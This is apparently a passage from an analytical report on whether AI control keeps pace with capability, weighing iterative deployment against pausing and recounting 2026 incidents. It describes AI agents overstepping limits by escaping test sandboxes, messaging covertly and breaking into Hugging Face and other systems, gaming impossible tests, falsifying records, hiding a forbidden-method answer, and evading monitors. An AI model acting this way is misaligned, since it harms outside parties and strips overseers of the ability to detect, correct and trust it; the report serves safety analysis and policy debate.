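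The trend may also be getting steeper. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

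Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Better algorithms supply only part of AI progress and more computing power supplies the rest, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Research also depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour alone must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra settles on about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve times.

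It is less clear that the acceleration will keep speeding itself up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks an explosion of progress after that is far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it.

How well iterative deployment works depends on the length of the testing cycle relative to the doubling time. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, a six-month cycle would span tenfold growth. If AI also helped developers finish the cycle in three months, growth over the cycle would stay at 3.2 times. AI can probably help developers diagnose faults and write new tests faster, but it can do less about failures that appear only after many people have used a model for a long time.

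### Failures that nobody can learn from

OpenAI treats uncertainty about AI as a reason to release models and learn from them, while MIRI's essay treats it as a reason to wait. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, developers should not build it until they know how to avoid that, because people can't learn from a failure that kills them. The argument also applies if people survive but permanently lose control, since they could no longer act on what they learned.

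Developers cannot observe a permanent loss of control and then try again, so their safeguards against it have to work the first time. Their confidence in those safeguards has to come from milder failures, such as deleted databases, evaded monitors and break-ins.

The essay argues that science does not require anyone to run the dangerous experiment. It cites the last 50,000 years as existing evidence that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. Many large animals died out in that period, around the time that people reached their part of the world. These extinctions show that such an advantage can be deadly, but they show less about AI, because humans design AI and the extinct animals had no part in designing humans. The essay also compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a 1954 tobacco industry advertisement and a 1997 Mobil advertisement about global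 warming. The comparison is harsh, since OpenAI has said it will act as if the risks are existential, but the essay is right that doubt about a danger is not evidence of safety.

Its strongest criticism concerns OpenAI's hope that AI will help align later AI. OpenAI's research on AI-written criticism, one of its examples, dates from June 2022. A year later the company announced that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The plan also depends on AI becoming able to solve the alignment problem before it becomes able to cause a global catastrophe, and nobody knows where either threshold lies or how far apart they are.

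### The case for practising

People who favour learning from each model can accept that there might be no recovering from a first catastrophic failure, and still argue that developers can prepare for it by raising the stakes in small steps. A company might let an agent read its code, then change a copy of the code, then change the real code with a person approving each edit. If the agent misbehaves at any step, the damage is limited and the company can learn from it before taking the next.

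Applying lessons from one model to the next works well against faults that appear at random. It works less well against a model that can tell which mistakes people could reverse, because such a model might behave well at every step until the irreversible one. Past products could not do this; a car, for example, does not recognise a crash test and brake better during it.

Developers can also practise on weaker models. If models become willing to resist people long before they are able to succeed, developers will have time to study real resistance and see which remedies stop it. There is some evidence of such a period. OpenAI's long-running model got around a security check while openly writing that it was doing so, which makes such a model easy to catch. The period would be much less useful if models learned to hide their intentions before they became dangerous, and evaluation awareness makes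 it harder to know whether that has happened.

The final reply is that waiting for a theory could be worse, since Pachocki doubts that researchers will have a good one soon. A company that stopped experimenting would have to choose its safety methods by argument alone, and arguments about AI can mislead. OpenAI once believed that AGI would arrive in a single leap, and it now thinks that belief misled it.

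This is a good argument for continuing experiments but a weaker one for building the next model, because researchers can keep experimenting on the models they already have. They would learn less about stronger models that way, but they are still discovering surprising behaviour in current ones. The practical question is how much developers should learn from each model before training its successor, which advocates of pacing also want them to consider.

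### Tools, economies and phase changes

Zvi Mowshowitz's view is closer to OpenAI's than the view in MIRI's essay is. He agrees that releasing models in steps helps for now, provided that developers take precautions and use what they learn partly to decide when to stop. He prefers releases that a company can withdraw, because the company can then be bolder. He disagrees with OpenAI about later models, rejecting three assumptions it makes about them.

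OpenAI assumes that AI will remain a "mere tool" that people direct. Mowshowitz thinks developers could build AI that way, but that competition would make it almost impossible to keep it that way. Customers will want agents that pursue goals by themselves, and companies will remove people from the process once they no longer contribute anything. This could happen even if every model did exactly what its users wanted, in which case fixing the models would not restore control.

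OpenAI also assumes that life will stay "economic normal". Mowshowitz uses the phrase to mean only that people's savings keep their value, the law protects their basic rights, and they can still get food, water and other necessities. Learning from mistakes depends on these conditions, because a society needs money, working institutions and time to correct what went wrong. Societies had all three when they made seat belts compulsory. An AI failure that destroyed these conditions would also destroy much of society's capacity to respond.

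Finally, OpenAI assumes that there will be no phase changes, meaning points at which old precautions stop working. Mowshowitz suggests that several have already happened, with GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first models that reasoned at length before answering. The most worrying kind would both make safeguards fail and make their failure more dangerous. For example, a model that becomes much better at deception can evade its monitors and do more harm once it has.

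A phase change could also undermine the use of several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer has six fixes from earlier models, and each has a two-in-three chance of still working on the next one. The outcome depends on what the fixes are for and whether they fail together.

| | Fixes fail independently | Fixes all work or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Six different dangers, so every fix must work | 9% chance of safety | 67% |
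| One danger, so any fix is enough | 99.9% | 67% |

Developers hope to be in the bottom left corner. Mowshowitz expects them to be closer to the bottom right, because the skills that get a model past one safeguard mostly get it past the others. He therefore counts the extra layers as at most one more chance. The two-in-three figure is invented.

### Facts and acceptable risk

Much of this dispute is about facts that research could help establish. Researchers can measure how well fixes carry over by applying an old model's fixes to a new one and counting the failures. They can test whether safeguards fail together by attacking several at once. They can also look for signs that models are willing to resist people before those models are able to succeed. It is much harder to find out in advance whether AI will be able to solve the alignment problem before it can cause a catastrophe.

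No experiment can determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people might agree that the next model has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still disagree about whether to build it. Under one of Jones's more cautious assumptions, a 10% risk is too high if AI brings only faster growth, but well within the limit if it also halves the death rate. The two people might also disagree about who is entitled to impose that risk on everyone else.

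Who should bear the burden of proof is also a question of values. MIRI's essay argues that a company that believes its product could cause human extinction must show that it will not. OpenAI could reply that nobody can prove this about any powerful technology, and that delay would lead to deaths. But a rule that allows development until someone proves the danger favours the developer whenever evidence is missing, as it always is for a first irreversible failure. OpenAI's September proposal on safety documentation moved the company somewhat closer to the essay's position.

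Mowshowitz and OpenAI mostly agree about what to do now but disagree about what later models will be like, so new evidence could lead them to agree. Such evidence probably wouldn't settle the disagreement between OpenAI and MIRI's essay, because they also differ on who should bear the risk while the evidence is coming in.

### Models at work inside the company

Iterative deployment treats public release as the important decision, but a company can use a model for months before releasing it. Outsiders who study only released models can therefore be months behind. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models could suggest a single jump in capability, at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes internal models.

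Internal use can also be riskier than public use. A customer's agent may be able to damage the customer's files, while a developer's own agent may be able to change the code, tests and monitoring the developer relies on to control later models.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined this with three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They imagined a typical AI company, based on public documents, and assumed it had sensible safeguards, including logging, restricted access and human review of code. They then asked how people could still lose control of a coding agent without any part of the system breaking.

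In one scenario, a company replaces its agent with a newer model. The agent's behaviour changes overnight, but its monitors are still set up for the old model. Staff may start using the new model before anyone has fully tested it or adjusted the monitors, so the lessons from the old model stop applying before the company has learned new ones.

In another scenario, staff grant exceptions to the access rules over several months and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agents write more code, but the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision makes sense on its own, but together they loosen every safeguard at once, because they all respond to the same pressure to get work done. The safeguards become correlated, as Mowshowitz fears, without any AI trying to defeat them. If researchers really are working ten times as fast, the pressure on reviewers must be considerable.

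The agent can also shape the standards people use to judge it. Later agents use its code and tests as examples, so a systematic mistake can end up in the tests that should catch it. Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so even a careful reviewer is more likely to check whether the code matches the explanation than whether the explanation is right.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the companies' public documents name someone who can expand the use of a model inside the company, but nobody who can reduce it. The documents also name nobody responsible for reporting incidents, assessing catastrophic risk, or pausing or restricting an agent. The companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so, but regulators cannot check undisclosed arrangements, and lessons from one model are of little use if nobody has clear authority to act on them.

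Another weakness is that the monitoring described in the documents runs after an agent finishes a session, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in use. OpenAI has since described monitoring that runs while the model is writing, which should reduce the delay, at least at OpenAI.

The study shows how control could weaken but doesn't measure how often this happens. Carlucci and colleagues did not observe any company at work, and they say that other analysts could reach different findings from the same documents. They also assume that the agent is not deliberately evading its monitors, so their scenarios leave out some of the worst cases. They recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the number of exceptions to the rules, and how much code agents produce relative to how much reviewers can check. The details would go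 to an auditor, and a summary would be made public. Such figures would reveal a slow decline in control that a test before release would miss.

### When every model passes

People could also lose control through a long series of models that all work properly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden jump in capability or any AI seeking power.

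They start by observing that these institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of the work and the thinking, institutions can function with less human participation, and people then have less influence when they vote, buy or refuse to work. Making each AI system do what its owner wants does not solve this problem, because a perfectly obedient system still helps a company manage without its staff, and competition from rivals with such systems forces it to.

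All of these systems could pass every test. Developers would then have no failures to base new tests on. A better model would make the problem worse, because people would have more reason to rely on it.

The process could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, suggests that people will first compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams do more work, competition will spread their way of working even if it gives less weight to what their human members value.

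Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, has a mathematical model of the same process in a single person. The AI can only give advice, and the person is always free to ignore it. Let *r* be the share of decisions in which the person does what the AI recommends. After each round of advice,

new *r* = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *b* × (1 − *r*),

where *b* is how strongly the advice builds reliance and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. Take *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.05, which are invented values. Someone who starts out fully independent follows the AI in 10% of decisions after one round, 54% after ten rounds and, in the end, 67%. A check at launch would find no reliance at all.

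Checking each piece of advice would not help much either, because advice can build reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway. How long people use the system also matters. In Oberman's example, an AI rewarded for users' approval does best by simply answering if a session lasts 15 rounds, but by building reliance if it lasts 16. Testers who stopped after 15 rounds would approve a system that behaves differently with people who use it for longer.

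Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature", and it leaves out people who use advice to form better plans of their own, but it is useful for comparing remedies. A cap on the AI's influence limits how much control the person can lose, and regularly erasing the AI's memory can remove its reason to make the person rely on it. Neither remedy undoes the effects of decisions the AI has already steered.

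Showing that whole societies would follow this path is much harder. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption is doubtful because people who are losing jobs and political power may well fight back while they still have votes. Dependence that people can realistically reverse also falls short of permanent disempowerment as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it.

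Evaluators would have to test people and institutions as well as models to find out whether people and institutions can still manage without AI. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic software for a week to see how its doctors manage, and repeat the test every year to learn whether they are getting worse. A government cannot do the same with an entire economy, so it would have to infer the answer from many smaller tests.

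## Has control grown with each release so far?

Control can improve from one model to the next and still fall behind the models' capabilities. Suppose people give a model 1 million tasks and it seriously misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000, causing 1,000 incidents. Its successor misbehaves in only 1 of every 10,000 tasks, but it is so useful that people give it 100 million, which leads to 10,000 incidents. To keep the number at 1,000, developers would have had to cut the rate to 1 in 100,000.

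Severity matters too. Total harm is

number of tasks × rate of misbehaviour × average harm per incident,

and the last term probably rises as well, because a model that runs a company's servers can do more damage than one that drafts its emails. If the average harm triples, total harm grows 30-fold even though the new model is ten times as reliable as the old one.

The second model did more total harm than the first, but it also did 100 times as much work, so the harm per task fell by 70%. Harm per task is a sensible measure for damage that people can repair or insure against, and most people would accept more of that damage in return for much more benefit. It is a poor measure of the risk of a permanent loss of control, which needs to happen only once. If one misbehaviour in a million led to such a loss, its probability would rise from 0.1% with the first model to 1% with the second, however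 much useful work the second model did.

### Measured improvements

Developers publish most of their measurements in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and that behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half. *Overview*, an online guide to the card, highlights two larger drops. Destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier. The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, fell from about 20% to almost zero.

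The improvement has not been steady. In June, Anthropic described the alignment of its next model, Mythos 5, as "slightly behind Mythos Preview", though ahead of most earlier Claude models. But Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside company's prompt injection test.

The best independent evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025 after studying more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's testers timed how long they took to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safety rules for many kinds of request. According to the UK government, the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an improvement of roughly 40-fold. The testers could still exploit some weakness in every system.

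This test measures how well a model resists misuse, which is only part of control. A model that refuses to help criminals may still ignore its own user's instructions. Several hours is also not long for a determined attacker, who has to succeed only once.

Anthropic's measurements cover more of Mythos Preview's own behaviour, but they depend on how the model behaves in tests. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 29% of the main behavioural test records that it was privately considering whether it was in a test. The company thought this rate was low enough that it still understood the model reasonably well. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether the problem was growing.

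Some results in the same card went the other way. When outside testers started Mythos Preview partway through a task in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Early versions also acted more aggressively than two previous models when another group of testers told them to pursue only a given goal against competitors. So a model can behave better on average but worse in particular circumstances, and those circumstances may matter more.

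### Best aligned and riskiest

Anthropic calls Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one with "the greatest alignment-related risk". The company explains this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, so the clients may end up in more danger.

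Anthropic gives three reasons why the same applies to a more capable model. When it misbehaves, it can cause more harm. It often solves problems in ways an ordinary user would not expect, which makes its work harder to check. And because it usually does well, people give it more freedom and watch it less. Even if a model misbehaves half as often per task as its predecessor, the total risk rises if heavier use and greater harm per incident together multiply the risk by more than two.

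The third reason comes from Anthropic's own use of the model. Staff found it unusually reliable, so they used it widely, often with more access and less supervision than they had given earlier models. They then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single test job, and it stopped similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it came across the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, then made sure the answer it submitted was not suspiciously accurate.

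Such concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, so only heavy use was likely to reveal it.

Before this internal use began, Anthropic for the first time kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments to catch problems. The staff found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards. Anthropic thinks the check missed it partly because the test sessions were too short, too few people were using the model, and the deadline encouraged testers to look for the most blatant faults. It admits it did not know how risky the early versions were when it started using them.

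Anthropic's response was much closer to what supporters of iterative deployment hope for. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response. It found no clear case of concealment in the final version. It then gave the model only to a limited group of outside users, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. Anthropic also reports that its monitoring had improved since the previous model.

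Anthropic still called the surprise "a concerning precedent". A few months later, in the card for Mythos 5.1, it reported being less certain about its models' risks because of a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest of those incidents happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could hack. The main one was an unreleased research model, and all had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found ways to leave one another messages, reach the internet and break into other organisations' systems.

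METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most did not take part. Those that did could share discoveries and divide the work, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone. Multiplying a rate of misbehaviour by a number of tasks would underestimate this danger, because that calculation treats every incident as separate.

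The agents were trying to pass a test that may have been partly impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the required answers. They then worried that the automatic scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and joined in anyway, while others refused.

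The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

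The damage was modest for an attack of this size. The dates show that OpenAI went a long time without understanding what was happening, which is more worrying.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI starts investigating an outage that the agents caused, and then repairs the affected system |
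| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a concerned customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. For about a week after the attack, nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing, so nobody there could correct or stop them. OpenAI started shutting down the tests once it found out, so it had not permanently lost control. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the incident was probably a deviation, since people contained it and the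 known damage was limited.

### How much did outsiders learn?

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR took no payment and calls the invitation an excellent precedent, but it also describes severe limits on the investigation. Three people had six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, and only seven agreed questions. Those questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

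The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without the report noting it. The amount of material was a bigger problem. It included about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. The investigators handed much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the records, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial.

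These limits affect some findings more than others. The agents' messages are direct evidence that they cooperated, but the account of their motives depends more on how an AI interpreted other AIs' reasoning.

*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) mainly criticizes OpenAI for choosing who investigated its own model and deciding what they could see, though it credits the company for inviting anyone at all. Jackson and Ford are right about the conflict of interest, which careful investigators can reduce but not remove. They also quote Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, who said that this incident was orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier documented cases of misalignment, and that another jump like it could be very dangerous.

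### Other developers' tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate for eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents.

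Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 records and missed a fourth case, which the company disclosed in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others. That rate, less than one case per 100 million records, is less reassuring than it looks because most of the records presumably came from work in which the model had neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything. It would be more useful to know how often models broke in when they could have, but nobody has published that figure.

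Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes this case, like Anthropic's, to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those at the other companies. At Meta and Anthropic, people had left access open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested.

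Google had known since July that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, but it said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. According to Willison (2026), Google told the newspaper that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target was a real company. If so, Gemini behaved better than the other models once it had broken in. But because Google stayed silent, other developers could not learn from its cases during the two months when they were investigating their own.

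Even AISI, which tests models for the British government, had an incident when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In AISI's words, agents took "sustained action against real people" beyond their task. In a separate test, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible problem, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert, although it did no damage. Impossible tasks seem to be a good way to find out how far a model will go, which makes it even more important to contain the tests properly.

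### Did the cycle work?

Supporters of iterative deployment can find this encouraging. The break-ins happened during tests, did limited damage, and exposed faults that developers could then work on. If the same models had first shown this behaviour while working for a hospital or a bank, they could have done far more harm.

Developers also changed their practices. OpenAI extended its monitoring and is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests.

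OpenAI's existing safeguards might have prevented much of the trouble. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test more than 100-fold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On this view, OpenAI knew how to control its models better but had not applied that knowledge to its tests. However, OpenAI ran these checks on a failure it had already studied and used to improve its monitors, so they are weaker evidence that it would catch a new kind of failure.

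Critics can reply that a safety test should find a danger before it hurts anyone outside. OpenAI's tests found the fault, but part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible.

The events of early July are even harder to reconcile with the hopeful account. OpenAI noticed a failure, repaired the system and resumed testing, roughly as iterative deployment recommends, but the agents regained internet access the day the repair was complete. The leaders handling the outage did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May, so OpenAI fixed the damaged system without understanding why the agents had damaged it.

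Events up to 19 July fit the critics' reading, while the changes developers made afterwards fit the supporters' reading. The next comparable tests will show whether those changes were enough. A good result would be that more capable models cause fewer break-ins when they have similar opportunities, and that staff notice any attempt within minutes. If incidents fall only because developers keep models further from the internet, developers will have improved containment but learned less about whether the models can be trusted without it.

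### Has control kept pace?

The incidents alone do not establish a trend. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Google disclosed its cases only when a newspaper asked, so 2026 may look worse than earlier years partly because more people were looking. Earlier models were also less able to break into anything. Comparing years would require every company to use the same method to count its models' attempts, the opportunities they had and the damage they did.

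The available evidence still suggests that control has fallen behind in the most demanding uses. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems, especially as risks now appear during development. The December findings in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggest the same.

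Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers quickly locked down their systems after the summer's break-ins, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. OpenAI's delay supports this argument. Stronger barriers would have helped, but the company also needed to recognise from warnings it already had that its agents were getting through the existing ones.

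This is consistent with the improvements in the system cards. Models can refuse harmful requests more often and misbehave less in ordinary work while the most capable ones become harder to supervise on long tasks. So the average customer may be safer with each release even as the worst plausible accident becomes more severe.

### The sceptical review

Even an alarming set of accidents does not establish that people will permanently lose control of AI. In October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and their co-authors published the most systematic case for caution about that conclusion, rating the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible". Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, covered all of that property, and had results that applied outside the laboratory.

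Uuk and colleagues gave that rating to six of the eight properties they examined. They called the evidence on whether AI can copy itself and survive independently "speculative" because the two studies had opposite results. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. No study scored highly on whether its results applied to real use. Uuk and colleagues concluded that regulators with limited resources should neither dismiss the risk nor divert resources from risks with stronger evidence.

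This warning is credible partly because three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has no obvious reason to play down the risks of AI. The authors also chose studies partly for how influential the studies were, which probably favoured striking results, and still found the evidence weak.

But the review did not score any of the 2026 incidents. Its search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models available up to the middle of that year. The review therefore describes what researchers knew a year before the summer's break-ins, although its publication date makes it look like an assessment of them.

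Uuk and colleagues found it unconfirmed whether reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its designers did not intend, would emerge under natural conditions. The attack on Hugging Face was a case of reward hacking that began in an artificial test but reached real systems, and nobody had staged it to demonstrate the danger. It is much weaker evidence of self-preservation than of reward hacking, since the agents seem to have been trying to pass their test rather than to survive. Anthropic likewise concluded that Mythos Preview's worst actions were attempts to complete a user's task by unwanted means, with no hidden goal behind them.

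How much this matters depends on what a loss of control would require. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence that any AI has lasting aims of its own, if that is what it would take. But they provide considerable evidence of the risk if a capable model that people have given enough access could cause a loss of control by recklessly pursuing an ordinary task.

Uuk and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may be unable to collect stronger evidence of the most dangerous properties responsibly. To show convincingly that an AI could escape and survive outside its developer's control, they might have to let it try. A regulator who required such proof before acting would have to wait for the accident that the regulation was meant to prevent.

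Their advice on resources remains sensible, but a regulator no longer has to choose so sharply between speculative risks and measurable harms, because the break-in at Hugging Face happened on a known date and left an identifiable victim with repair costs. Isolating test systems and monitoring agents as they work would help prevent another break-in, and would also help against people who use AI for ordinary hacking.
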